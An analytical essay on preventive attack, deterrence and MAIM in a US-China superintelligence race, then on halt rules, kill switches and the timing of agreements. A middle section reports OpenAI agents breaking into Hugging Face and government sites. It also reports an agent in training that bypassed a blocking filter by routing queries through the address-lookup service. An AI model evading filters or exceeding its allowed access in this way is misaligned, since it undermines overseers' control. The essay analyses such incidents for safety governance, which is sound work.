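In the extreme case, a state expects its rival's superintelligence to leave it helpless. The state would then concede everything after the shift, because it would have no chance of winning a fight. In the example, attacking is worth 0.5 to the state and waiting is worth only 0.2.

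Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies this reasoning to China and the United States. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on artificial superintelligence (ASI) to disempower it almost totally, ending either Communist Party rule or China's status as a great power. The main reason is that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI automates AI research. China also could not rely on American promises of restraint, because international pressure would no longer constrain a dominant United States.

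Delaney considers whether the United States could get around this by building the promise into the AI itself. The AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to train a successor without the same rule. That would address the commitment problem, and Rendall and colleagues also note that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. But China would have to verify that the rule was in its rival's most secret system, and American leaders may not want to limit their own options.

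Fearon doubts that the shift would be so decisive. He argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would not let a country safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. AGI would change that only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

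Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also respond with decoys, better-isolated communications and random movements. In Powell's terms, a declining state with a secure arsenal would keep some share later, because it could still resist demands on anything vital.

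*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House, reaches a similar conclusion about conventional war. It argues that armies adapt to each other, so even perfect intelligence would rarely bring an easy strategic victory.

Fearon's argument seems strong against the fear of conquest, because the threat of nuclear retaliation can deter a government from invading. He concedes that the argument would fail if AGI could control the minds of enemy leaders, though he considers that possibility fanciful. It also doesn't address a state's fear that its rival will lose control of a superintelligence, since the threat of retaliation can't deter a government from making a mistake.

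### Whether the losing state would see it coming

A state can launch a preventive attack only if it notices the shift early enough. Delaney points out that if progress is too fast, China may not notice until it is too late, and if progress is too slow, the United States may never get a decisive lead. The danger of an attack is greatest in between, when the change takes months or years.

Spies could probably tell China a good deal about what American companies were building, but they would have more trouble finding out what the technology would do once it existed. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. They might therefore see American progress without feeling threatened.

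Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, expects the shift to be gradual. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that its advantages will often take years to turn into products or weapons. If so, the shift would resemble the four small drops in Powell's model. Mazarr also finds that neither government seems to see a moment of strategic defeat approaching, and that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual.

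This is reassuring about attitudes so far, but beliefs can change faster than technology spreads. Evidence such as METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up could change them.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps argues that the danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states may misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage argues, in effect, that speed is itself the danger because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Powell's model gives another reason to side with Brundage, because even states that see the shift in power perfectly clearly may fight if it comes too fast for one to compensate the other.

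### Whether an attack would work

A state worried about a rival's AI project could try to sabotage it, a step short of all-out war. Powell's model leaves out this option, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on.

Suppose a state's present position is worth 0.5 to it, and either domination by its rival or an all-out war would leave it with 0. The state believes there is some chance that the rival's project will end in domination, and some chance that sabotage would stop the project permanently. Sabotage has no downside for the state unless it leads to all-out war.

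| Chance that the project ends in domination | Chance that sabotage stops it | Highest risk of all-out war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 70% | 10% | 19% |
| 70% | 50% | 54% |

A state that is fairly sure it is about to lose everything will rationally accept enormous risks. But the figures depend heavily on how bad the state thinks nuclear war would be. If it values nuclear war at −1 instead of 0, the last figure falls from 54% to 13%. Sabotage that only delayed the project would also be worth less, unless the state could use the extra time to catch up or negotiate.

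Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection, notes that some ways of attacking an AI project would be cheap, so a state might try them even if they were unlikely to succeed. It might also hope to avoid retaliation by hiding its role. But Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide will probably do less damage.

The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a losing state either. If each side damaged the other's AI industry, the losing state would lose less than the leader. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and its rival might doubt that the leader would carry out that threat after a limited attack.

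A losing state also has alternatives to striking first. China could let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results and try to apply them better. Mueller says preventive action could then be counterproductive, since it would damage the research China wanted to copy. Delaney suggests Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI.

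### Why the leader may be more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analysed three scenarios for RAND and judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A state that has just won the race may therefore be more likely to strike first than one that is losing.

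Powell's condition suggests that one reason is that a state with a monopoly on AGI expects to decline as soon as its rival catches up, and a very strong state is hard to compensate. The table keeps c at 0.1 and δ at 0.8.

| Chance of winning now | Value of attacking now | Lowest later chance at which peace holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The weakest state in the table will accept a fall of 0.175 without fighting, while the strongest will accept a fall of only 0.05. A strong state can already demand most of the benefits, so its rival has little left to offer it. The strong state is also more likely to have the means to attack effectively.

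The same comparison gives reason to doubt that a weak state would attack out of desperation. If its chance of winning now is 0.3, attacking is worth 0.2, and its rival can immediately concede at least that much. The state then has no reason to attack, however bad its prospects.

A later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept both conclusions. According to passages quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025), an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. The likelihood also depends on the costs and effectiveness of an attack, and on whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

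### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). If a state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because the state would know this, it would not try.

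They argue, in a passage Mazarr quotes at length, that rivals would act without waiting to see whether the state could control a superintelligence, because either outcome would be intolerable. If the state kept control, it could dominate the others, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone's survival.

Hendrycks and his co-authors claimed both that this is already how things stand and that governments should make the arrangement more stable. Delaney separates the two claims and breaks the first into three steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

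- China expects to be disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70%).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM stops the United States from building superintelligence alone. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. This might not lead to war, since the United States might carry on in better-protected sites, but it is a large risk for a strategy meant to bring stability. The percentages are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney notes that the steps influence each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

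### Unclear red lines and poor visibility

Critics doubt that either side could tell when to attack. An AI project has no obvious point at which a rival could no longer tolerate it. Even recursive self-improvement, the most natural candidate, would happen gradually. A state could keep each increase in computing power small enough that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered their critics, and Delaney draws on that exchange to set out the arguments on both sides. One reply is that a vague threat can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO never would. Another reply is that the attacks themselves could reveal what provokes them. China would probably start with small attacks, which would show that it was serious and leave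 time to negotiate.

The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing. Both sides can see an aircraft cross a border, but they may honestly disagree about whether an AI project has crossed a line. Brundage distinguishes a preventive strike from a threat to punish violations of well-defined safety standards. The line would be much clearer if rivals had agreed on such standards, but they would then have a treaty enforced by a threat.

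Even a clear line would be of little use if nobody could see who had crossed it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), three RAND researchers predicted that each side would watch the other obsessively and might misread what it saw. They feared this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney counters that American companies probably can't keep determined spies out, so China would know a lot about their progress. But rivals with only partial knowledge of a company's unreleased models might assume the worst.

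### Protected projects and escalation

An attack might also fail to stop a determined state, which could move its work underground or spread it across many sites. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could prevent the attack.

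Delaney replies that computing power is still highly concentrated, and that protecting it would take time and money, which might let China catch up. The two sides are partly talking about different goals. An attacker would need to hit a great many targets to cripple a country's AI industry, but far fewer to delay its leading project by six months, which is all Delaney's second step requires. Because delay alone does not remove the threat, the attacker would then have to keep attacking or reach an agreement.

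Repeated attacks raise the risk of escalation. AI infrastructure supports much of a country's economy and armed forces, so the country may see an attack as an attempt to weaken it before a wider war. Attacks on a nuclear-armed rival's civilian AI projects would also break strong norms, though cyberattacks may be an exception because they have become common. Delaney counters that strategic norms can change quickly and that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could also make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to slow its own AI development.

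That offer is probably the best part of the case for MAIM, because it would turn a threat into a bargain. Without it, the United States would wonder whether China was sabotaging American projects to overtake them. American leaders might still refuse the offer to avoid looking weak, or think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" led to little action.

### Staying vulnerable or becoming harder to attack

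Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. MAD worked because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM works only if striking first is effective. Mazarr therefore proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make those projects hard to attack anyway.

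Making MAIM work and discouraging attacks require opposite policies. Delaney explains that the first aim would mean putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoiding the very highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening. The second would mean protecting and dispersing the data centres. Mueller doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

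Protection seems the better choice because it doesn't require either government to judge correctly when to start a conflict. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. This approach does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down.

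But protection also changes the balance of power while it is being built. In the sabotage example, a state that is 70% sure of domination has a 50% chance of stopping the project now. If it expects that chance to fall to 10% in two years, it has a reason to act soon. Steady work that begins well before the race becomes close is therefore safer than a sudden programme to move everything underground.

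Protecting an AI project from attack would not help against loss of control either. If a rival's superintelligence might destroy everyone, making the project impossible to stop removes one of the last safeguards. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that including accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment in a game-theoretic model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Fear of domination, by contrast, mainly gives the weaker side a reason to attack.

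### What leaders believe

Leaders will act on their beliefs about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Fearon may be right that nuclear deterrence would survive, but a leader who thought otherwise might attack. Mueller says strategic desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race might feel similarly desperate.

Mueller therefore advises a government that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its power. The American government can do little about this alone, because AI companies' claims get much more attention and the companies attract investment by promising dramatic results. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Convincing leaders that AI will be immensely powerful makes a preventive attack more likely, but few people would want leaders to remain ignorant of something so important. A reasonable compromise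 is to explain the obstacles to dominance, including what nuclear weapons would still deter, as carefully as AI's potential.

RAND exercises offer limited evidence of how such beliefs affect decisions. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond to a new AGI. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the usual government procedures through which someone might have discovered that their belief was mistaken.

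## Comparing the time to respond with the time to decide

People responding to an AI crisis have to detect that something is wrong, judge what it means, get the agreement of everyone who has a say, and then act. If these steps take longer than the threat takes to cause harm, the response will come too late, however good the decision is.

American officials used a similar breakdown for START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) recounts that a 1989 assessment separated collecting information, evaluating how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Timing each step separately is worthwhile because it shows which one is slowest, and speeding up the others achieves little. For example, a switch that turns off a model in a second helps little if three executives need a day to agree to use it.

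### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August that the most serious alerts from its monitoring system would page its safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On September 20, an AI agent in training was looking for obscure information in an environment that should have had no internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that its searches were inconclusive, so it tried to contact a public chatbot. A filter blocked the direct request, so the agent sent its questions through the service that looks up website addresses. It tested the connection with a simple question about France and then sent 18 requests for help with its task.

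The times below come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, except the deadline, which follows from the August rule.

| Time since the first successful query | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
| 42 minutes | The half hour allowed by the August rule runs out |
| About 2 hours 42 minutes | Staff stop the run by hand |

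OpenAI detected the problem fairly quickly, but deciding what to do and acting on it took two hours longer than the rule allowed. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to a company statement in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff may have assumed the run was harmless because it was still going. A rule that relies on an automatic stop also needs to specify who will step in if the stop fails.

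This delay seems to have done little harm, since the agent was only asking a chatbot for help. The July incident was much worse. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A group that large could do a lot of harm in two and a half hours.

OpenAI stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, summarising a company post from November, says the halt lasted 11 days, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says training resumed on October 1. The pause would then have begun on September 20. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the decision to halt development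 came only hours after a disclosure on September 25. If so, OpenAI's other top models may have kept training for up to five of the 11 days. The public also didn't learn of the incident until September 25.

OpenAI had said it would resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences again. After July, it had cut most of the training environment's outside connections but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of these. The company therefore restarted training with no internet access.

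On November 9 it announced Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job has an identification number, and the software running the models checks it with Control Room before producing any output. Once someone stops the job, it gets no more output, even if its own code ignores the order.

With Control Room, the September run would have ended after about 43 minutes if staff had used their full half hour. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would hardly change the total. Letting the monitor give the order would save much more time. The Insider reports that the monitor, a second AI model that watches the first, can do this. If it had done so in September, the run could have ended in under 13 minutes, nearly all of them spent on detection.

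### When to wait for better evidence

Stopping immediately isn't always right, because most alarms may be false. In an invented example, an alarm has a 2% chance of being real, a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and halting would do 10. Halting in time always prevents the disaster.

Ignoring the alarm costs 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 on average, so halting is better than doing nothing. A third option is to run a free and perfect test, and halt only if the alarm turns out to be real. If f is the chance that a real threat does its harm before the test ends, waiting costs

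0.02 × [1,000f + 10(1 − f)] = 0.2 + 19.8f.

This is less than 10 as long as f is below about 49%. If real threats strike at a constant rate, the test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 68% of the average time before a real threat does harm.

A more credible alarm leaves much less room for waiting:

| Chance that the alarm is real | Highest chance of harm during the test at which waiting is better than halting |
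|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% |

Real tests also make mistakes. If this one missed a tenth of real threats, the 49% limit would fall to about 44%.

Often the best choice is to pause during the test and resume if the alarm was false. Suppose a short pause causes a loss of 1 instead of 10. If the alarm has a 2% chance of being real, pausing first is better than waiting when a real threat has more than about a 5% chance of doing its harm during the test. The less people lose by stopping and restarting, the less evidence they need before stopping.

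These sums include everyone's losses. A company that would bear only a tenth of the losses from a disaster would lose 2 on average by ignoring the alarm and 10 by halting, so it would not halt even if it had more time to think.

### The PHP flaws

In other cases, people think they have plenty of time until new technology shortens it. The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation said people had known about two serious flaws in it since at least 2024, but work on a fix had stalled because every proposal had drawbacks. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026), the foundation blamed the delay on the security team's decision process and a lack of resources.

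A BBC correspondent quoted in ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* gave a more forgiving explanation, saying that researchers in 2024 couldn't work out how anyone would carry out an attack. Both accounts may be right, since slow decisions do no visible damage while nobody can exploit a flaw.

The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that by early August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif had built working attacks on the flaws, partly with AI tools and partly with their own expertise. OpenAI and another security company, Wiz, later found the flaws independently. The researchers worked on repairs with PHP's developers for about two months, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026), and planned to announce the flaws and the fixes together.

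Attackers were trying to exploit the bug before it was announced on October 21. Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk* reports that Amazon's security team detected an attempted attack on a decoy system on October 17. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protections about nine hours before the announcement. It saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it.

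Most website owners therefore learned of the danger after the attacks had begun. Many could not install a fix, because about 1.5 million of the 2.6 million servers that reported their PHP version were running a version that had no fix. Even a prompt fix can come too late. In July, attackers were exploiting a flaw in the website software WordPress about 90 minutes after its developers released a patch, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

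Owners could still disconnect, and cybersecurity agencies told them to update immediately or go offline. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026) lists Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation among those whose sites went down. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

As of October 24, the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack. The shutdowns and Cloudflare's filters may be part of the reason. Going offline for a short time usually does far less harm than letting an attacker take over a server, so many owners were probably right to do it before they knew whether anyone would attack them.

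An earlier warning would have given owners more time to prepare, but it would also have made a leak more likely. Cloudflare's filters partly avoided this problem because they protected customers who didn't have to know about the flaws or agree to act. A small group that can act for everyone else is especially valuable when the danger has to stay secret.

### Rules fixed in advance

A halt rule lets people do most of the judging and agreeing before the emergency, as General Clay did with his plan for the Berlin airlift. It can also shift the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's August rule, anyone who wants to keep a run going has to show the alert is false. Without the rule, those who wanted to stop might have had to prove the danger was real, which is difficult in half an hour.

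A good rule needs a clear trigger. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28 that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk. The trigger can then be the failure of one of the safety case's assumptions. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, so the first successful query was already enough reason to stop.

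False alarms are the main drawback. In the example with a 2% chance of a real threat, 49 out of 50 alarms are false. Halting for all 50 loses 500 and prevents one disaster that would lose 1,000, so the rule is worthwhile. If a more sensitive monitor raised 200 alarms for each real threat, halting every time would lose 2,000, more than the disaster would. Staff might also start to dismiss the alarms, which would bring back the delay that the rule was meant to remove. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a halt. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much is lost under its rules in practice.

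The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's August monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company in a close race will be tempted to monitor less if its rivals don't bear a similar cost.

Control Room is designed to block all model output if it breaks down. That is safer than the September arrangement, in which the run continued when the automatic stop failed. But a fault in Control Room, or a saboteur who disabled it, could halt safe research.

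Who can order a shutdown also matters. Stan describes one bill in Congress that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system shut down and another that would leave the decision to the companies. An official may be more willing than a company to shut a system down when outsiders would bear most of the harm. But officials can only act on what they know, and companies can be slow to tell them. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, OpenAI took 84 days to notify an Australian agency that OpenAI's agents had breached a government portal.

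Halt rules work best while a model is still inside one company's systems. After release, a large model may run in data centres around the world, including some that its developer doesn't control. This is one reason experts cited by Stan doubt that a kill switch would be enough.

### How short warning makes fear grow

A company can halt its own training without threatening anyone, but when hostile states prepare to respond quickly, the preparation can itself create danger. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why with the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and knowing that the other has the same fear gives each a further reason to shoot first.

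Unlike Powell's declining state, the householder and the burglar don't have to expect to be weaker later. They can end up fighting simply because each fears that the other will attack out of fear.

If warning time is short and a surprise attack would destroy a state's ability to respond, the state may have to act on an ambiguous alarm before it can check whether the alarm is real. Its rival knows this and worries about being attacked by mistake, so it puts its own forces on alert. The first state sees those precautions as preparations for an attack and becomes willing to act on even weaker evidence. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that weapons that reward haste are dangerous for this reason even if neither government is aggressive.

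Each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. Suppose each side has a 2% chance of attacking even if it feels safe, and this chance rises by half a percentage point for every point of probability it puts on an attack by the other. Fear of the original 2% raises each side's chance to 3%, fear of the 3% raises it to 3.5%, and so on up to 4%. If the chance instead rises by 0.9 points for every point, it reaches 20%. If it rises by a full point or more, it keeps increasing until both sides are certain to attack. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest change in how strongly each side reacts can matter much more than the original danger.

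More time weakens the reaction because a state can check an alarm before responding to it. A force that can survive an attack also weakens the reaction, because its owner doesn't have to respond immediately. This strengthens Mazarr's case for making AI projects hard to attack.

AI agents could also cause new kinds of ambiguous alarms. OpenAI's agents got into government systems though no one at the company intended it. If a government found a rival country's agents in its military networks, it would have to guess whether somebody had sent them or lost control of them. A hotline could help, but only if the developer already knew what its agents were doing.

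### When an agreement runs out of time

Even when a crisis develops over months, the time available for calculation can shrink. Gan examines how this can happen during an agreed pause in AI development. In his main example, two countries agree to pause for 36 months, and the follower, which is six months behind, might secretly resume development. The leader's response window is the time it has to detect this and restart before the follower catches up.

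The window is initially longer than the six-month gap. Gan assumes that about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This spread closes only about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap shrinks. The follower then relies increasingly on its own, slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

While both countries keep the agreement, the capability gap stays the same, but in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power and needs less time to catch up.

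| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

Before monitoring costs, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other country detects it in time and restarts. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 32%. By month 24, monitoring well enough to reach that chance costs so much that both countries would rather race without an agreement, which is worth 1.0 to each.

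A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach that 32%. Since the pause is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the baseline cost, spending 1.5 buys enough monitoring to reach 32% in 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the countries could still deter cheating but would not be willing to pay for the monitoring required.

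Each month the leader takes to act after detecting a breach shortens the agreement by about four months. The last workable date moves from month 18.9 with no delay to month 14.8 with a one-month delay and month 10.9 with a two-month delay. A fixed standard for detection can also become inadequate as the pause continues. Detecting a breach ten months after it begins is soon enough if it begins at the start of the pause, but too late if it begins at month 12.

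Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable through month 31.8, after which the planned restart would come before a cheating country could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes more valuable, and the baseline date moves to month 25.5.

The dates are illustrative. Gan chose the values that the countries put on each outcome, took several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and says that the results are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates are also sensitive to the assumed danger. The scenario's figures imply an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start of the pause. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable until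 safety research has made racing less dangerous. Under this assumption, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan also treats being overtaken as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the planned restart. The window matters as much as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for coercion.

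Even so, the reason for the shrinking window is persuasive. If computing power keeps growing, a rival can break out faster even if nobody's AI has improved. Officials who watched only the gap between the two countries' models would miss this. An agreement that also limited new computing power could slow or prevent this change.

The minimum level of monitoring is enough to deter a rational country from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

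Gan assumes that every reported breach is real. If reports could be wrong, restarting the race automatically would be risky. With his baseline values, answering a real breach gains the leader 0.4, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the follower advances is worth 0.6. Restarting over a false report leaves the leader 1.5 worse off if the follower then races too. The leader should restart only if it is at least 79% sure that the report is true. By contrast, the company in the earlier example should halt its own training when the chance of a real threat is only 1%. A government that adopts an automatic rule for restarting a race needs much stronger evidence to trigger it, and has to allow time to collect that evidence.

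## Checking whether people and AI models decide as the theory assumes

A remedy that changes incentives works only if the people in charge respond to those incentives. In the 1980s, political scientists debated whether leaders do, using nuclear deterrence as their example. In nuclear deterrence, a state tries to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain.

### The dispute over rational deterrence

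Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein studied crises in detail and concluded that leaders often don't calculate as deterrence theory assumes. Lebow considers the theory inherently and seriously flawed, and doubts that refining it would make it fit the evidence better.

Some of the errors these critics describe are honest misperceptions. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful may assume that its rival knows this too. Other errors are motivated, which means that people believe what they need to be true. A leader under strong domestic pressure not to back down may become convinced that the other side will, and then explain away every warning. Better information can correct an honest misperception, but it is much less likely to change the mind of someone with a strong reason to ignore it.

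Christopher Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, replied that the case studies were too biased to test the theory. Suppose 100 states consider an attack and threats deter 90 of them. The other ten cause crises, so a scholar who studies only crises will see deterrence fail every time. Scholars also classified the same events differently. One study counted the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, a Taiwanese-held island that China shelled, as a success for deterrence. Another counted it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because it wasn't acute enough.

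Achen and Snidal also argued that the theory is about what leaders do, not how they think. They disagreed with each other about whether leaders often do anything like an expected-value calculation, but thought the theory could be right either way, as long as leaders' behaviour followed the axioms of rational choice. Defenders of this view often cite athletes, who can play superbly without knowing any physics.

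Robert Jervis, in *Rational Deterrence*, found the comparison between statesmen and athletes unhelpful because statesmen face far more complicated situations, deal with far fewer of them and rarely get clear feedback. Nobody can practise a race to superintelligence the way a tennis player practises shots, by hitting thousands and seeing where they land.

Jervis agreed that rational theories could explain some of the critics' findings, but he thought many others, such as inconsistent behaviour and poor policies, did not fit any assumption of rationality. He added that such theories take leaders' beliefs and values as given, so somebody has to find those out separately. This matters for AI because a leader who puts the risk of disaster at 5% may be in a different game from one who puts it at 20%, and game theory can't predict which of them will be in charge.

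Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, is the main alternative. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* keeps the incentives of the standard deterrence games but assumes that the players follow prospect theory. These players judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they will often gamble to avoid a loss. Suppose a loss of x hurts by the square root of x. A certain loss of 50 then hurts by 7.1, while an even chance of losing 110 hurts by only 5.2 on average, so the player gambles even though the gamble loses 55 on average. A company that thinks of first place as its own might likewise take risks to avoid losing the lead that it would never have taken to gain it.

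### What each side makes of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a blockade on October 22. On October 27 a Soviet officer shot down an American spy plane over the island, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

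Defenders of rational deterrence can point out that both leaders drew back as war came closer. Achen and Snidal reconstructed Kennedy's thinking as a rational calculation but warned readers not to treat this as evidence for the theory. They wanted to show that anyone can easily produce such a story and that it proves little without other evidence. They thought the critics' stories had the same weakness.

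Lebow has argued that American attempts at deterrence helped to provoke the Cuban missile crisis, since Khrushchev was partly reacting to American missiles and boasts of nuclear superiority. If so, Khrushchev may still have been rational, in which case the crisis would count more against threats as a policy than against the theory. Jervis notes that deterrence was central to American foreign policy and that people's politics affected what they concluded about Khrushchev's rationality.

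Kennedy's estimate of the danger in the Cuban missile crisis doesn't show whether he decided as the theory assumes. According to Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), Kennedy put the chance of disaster "between 1 out of 3 and even". Suppose a nuclear war is worth −100 and a peaceful Soviet withdrawal 0. A blockade with a one-in-three chance of war is worth about −33, so it was rational only if leaving the missiles in place would have been worse than that. Kennedy may have thought so, perhaps because he expected a worse confrontation later, or he may never have weighed the odds this way. Achen and Snidal advise heavily discounting leaders' accounts of their own thinking, which leaves little basis for choosing between the two readings.

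Zagare (2014) surveyed game theorists' attempts to explain the crisis and judged all of them incomplete or deficient. Schelling's explanation, for instance, conflicts with the consensus about what happened. The game of Chicken is also an awkward model of nuclear peace, because mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium in it. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* objects that theorists who use Chicken have to assume that states are rational when others deter them but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction themselves.

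### A race played by people

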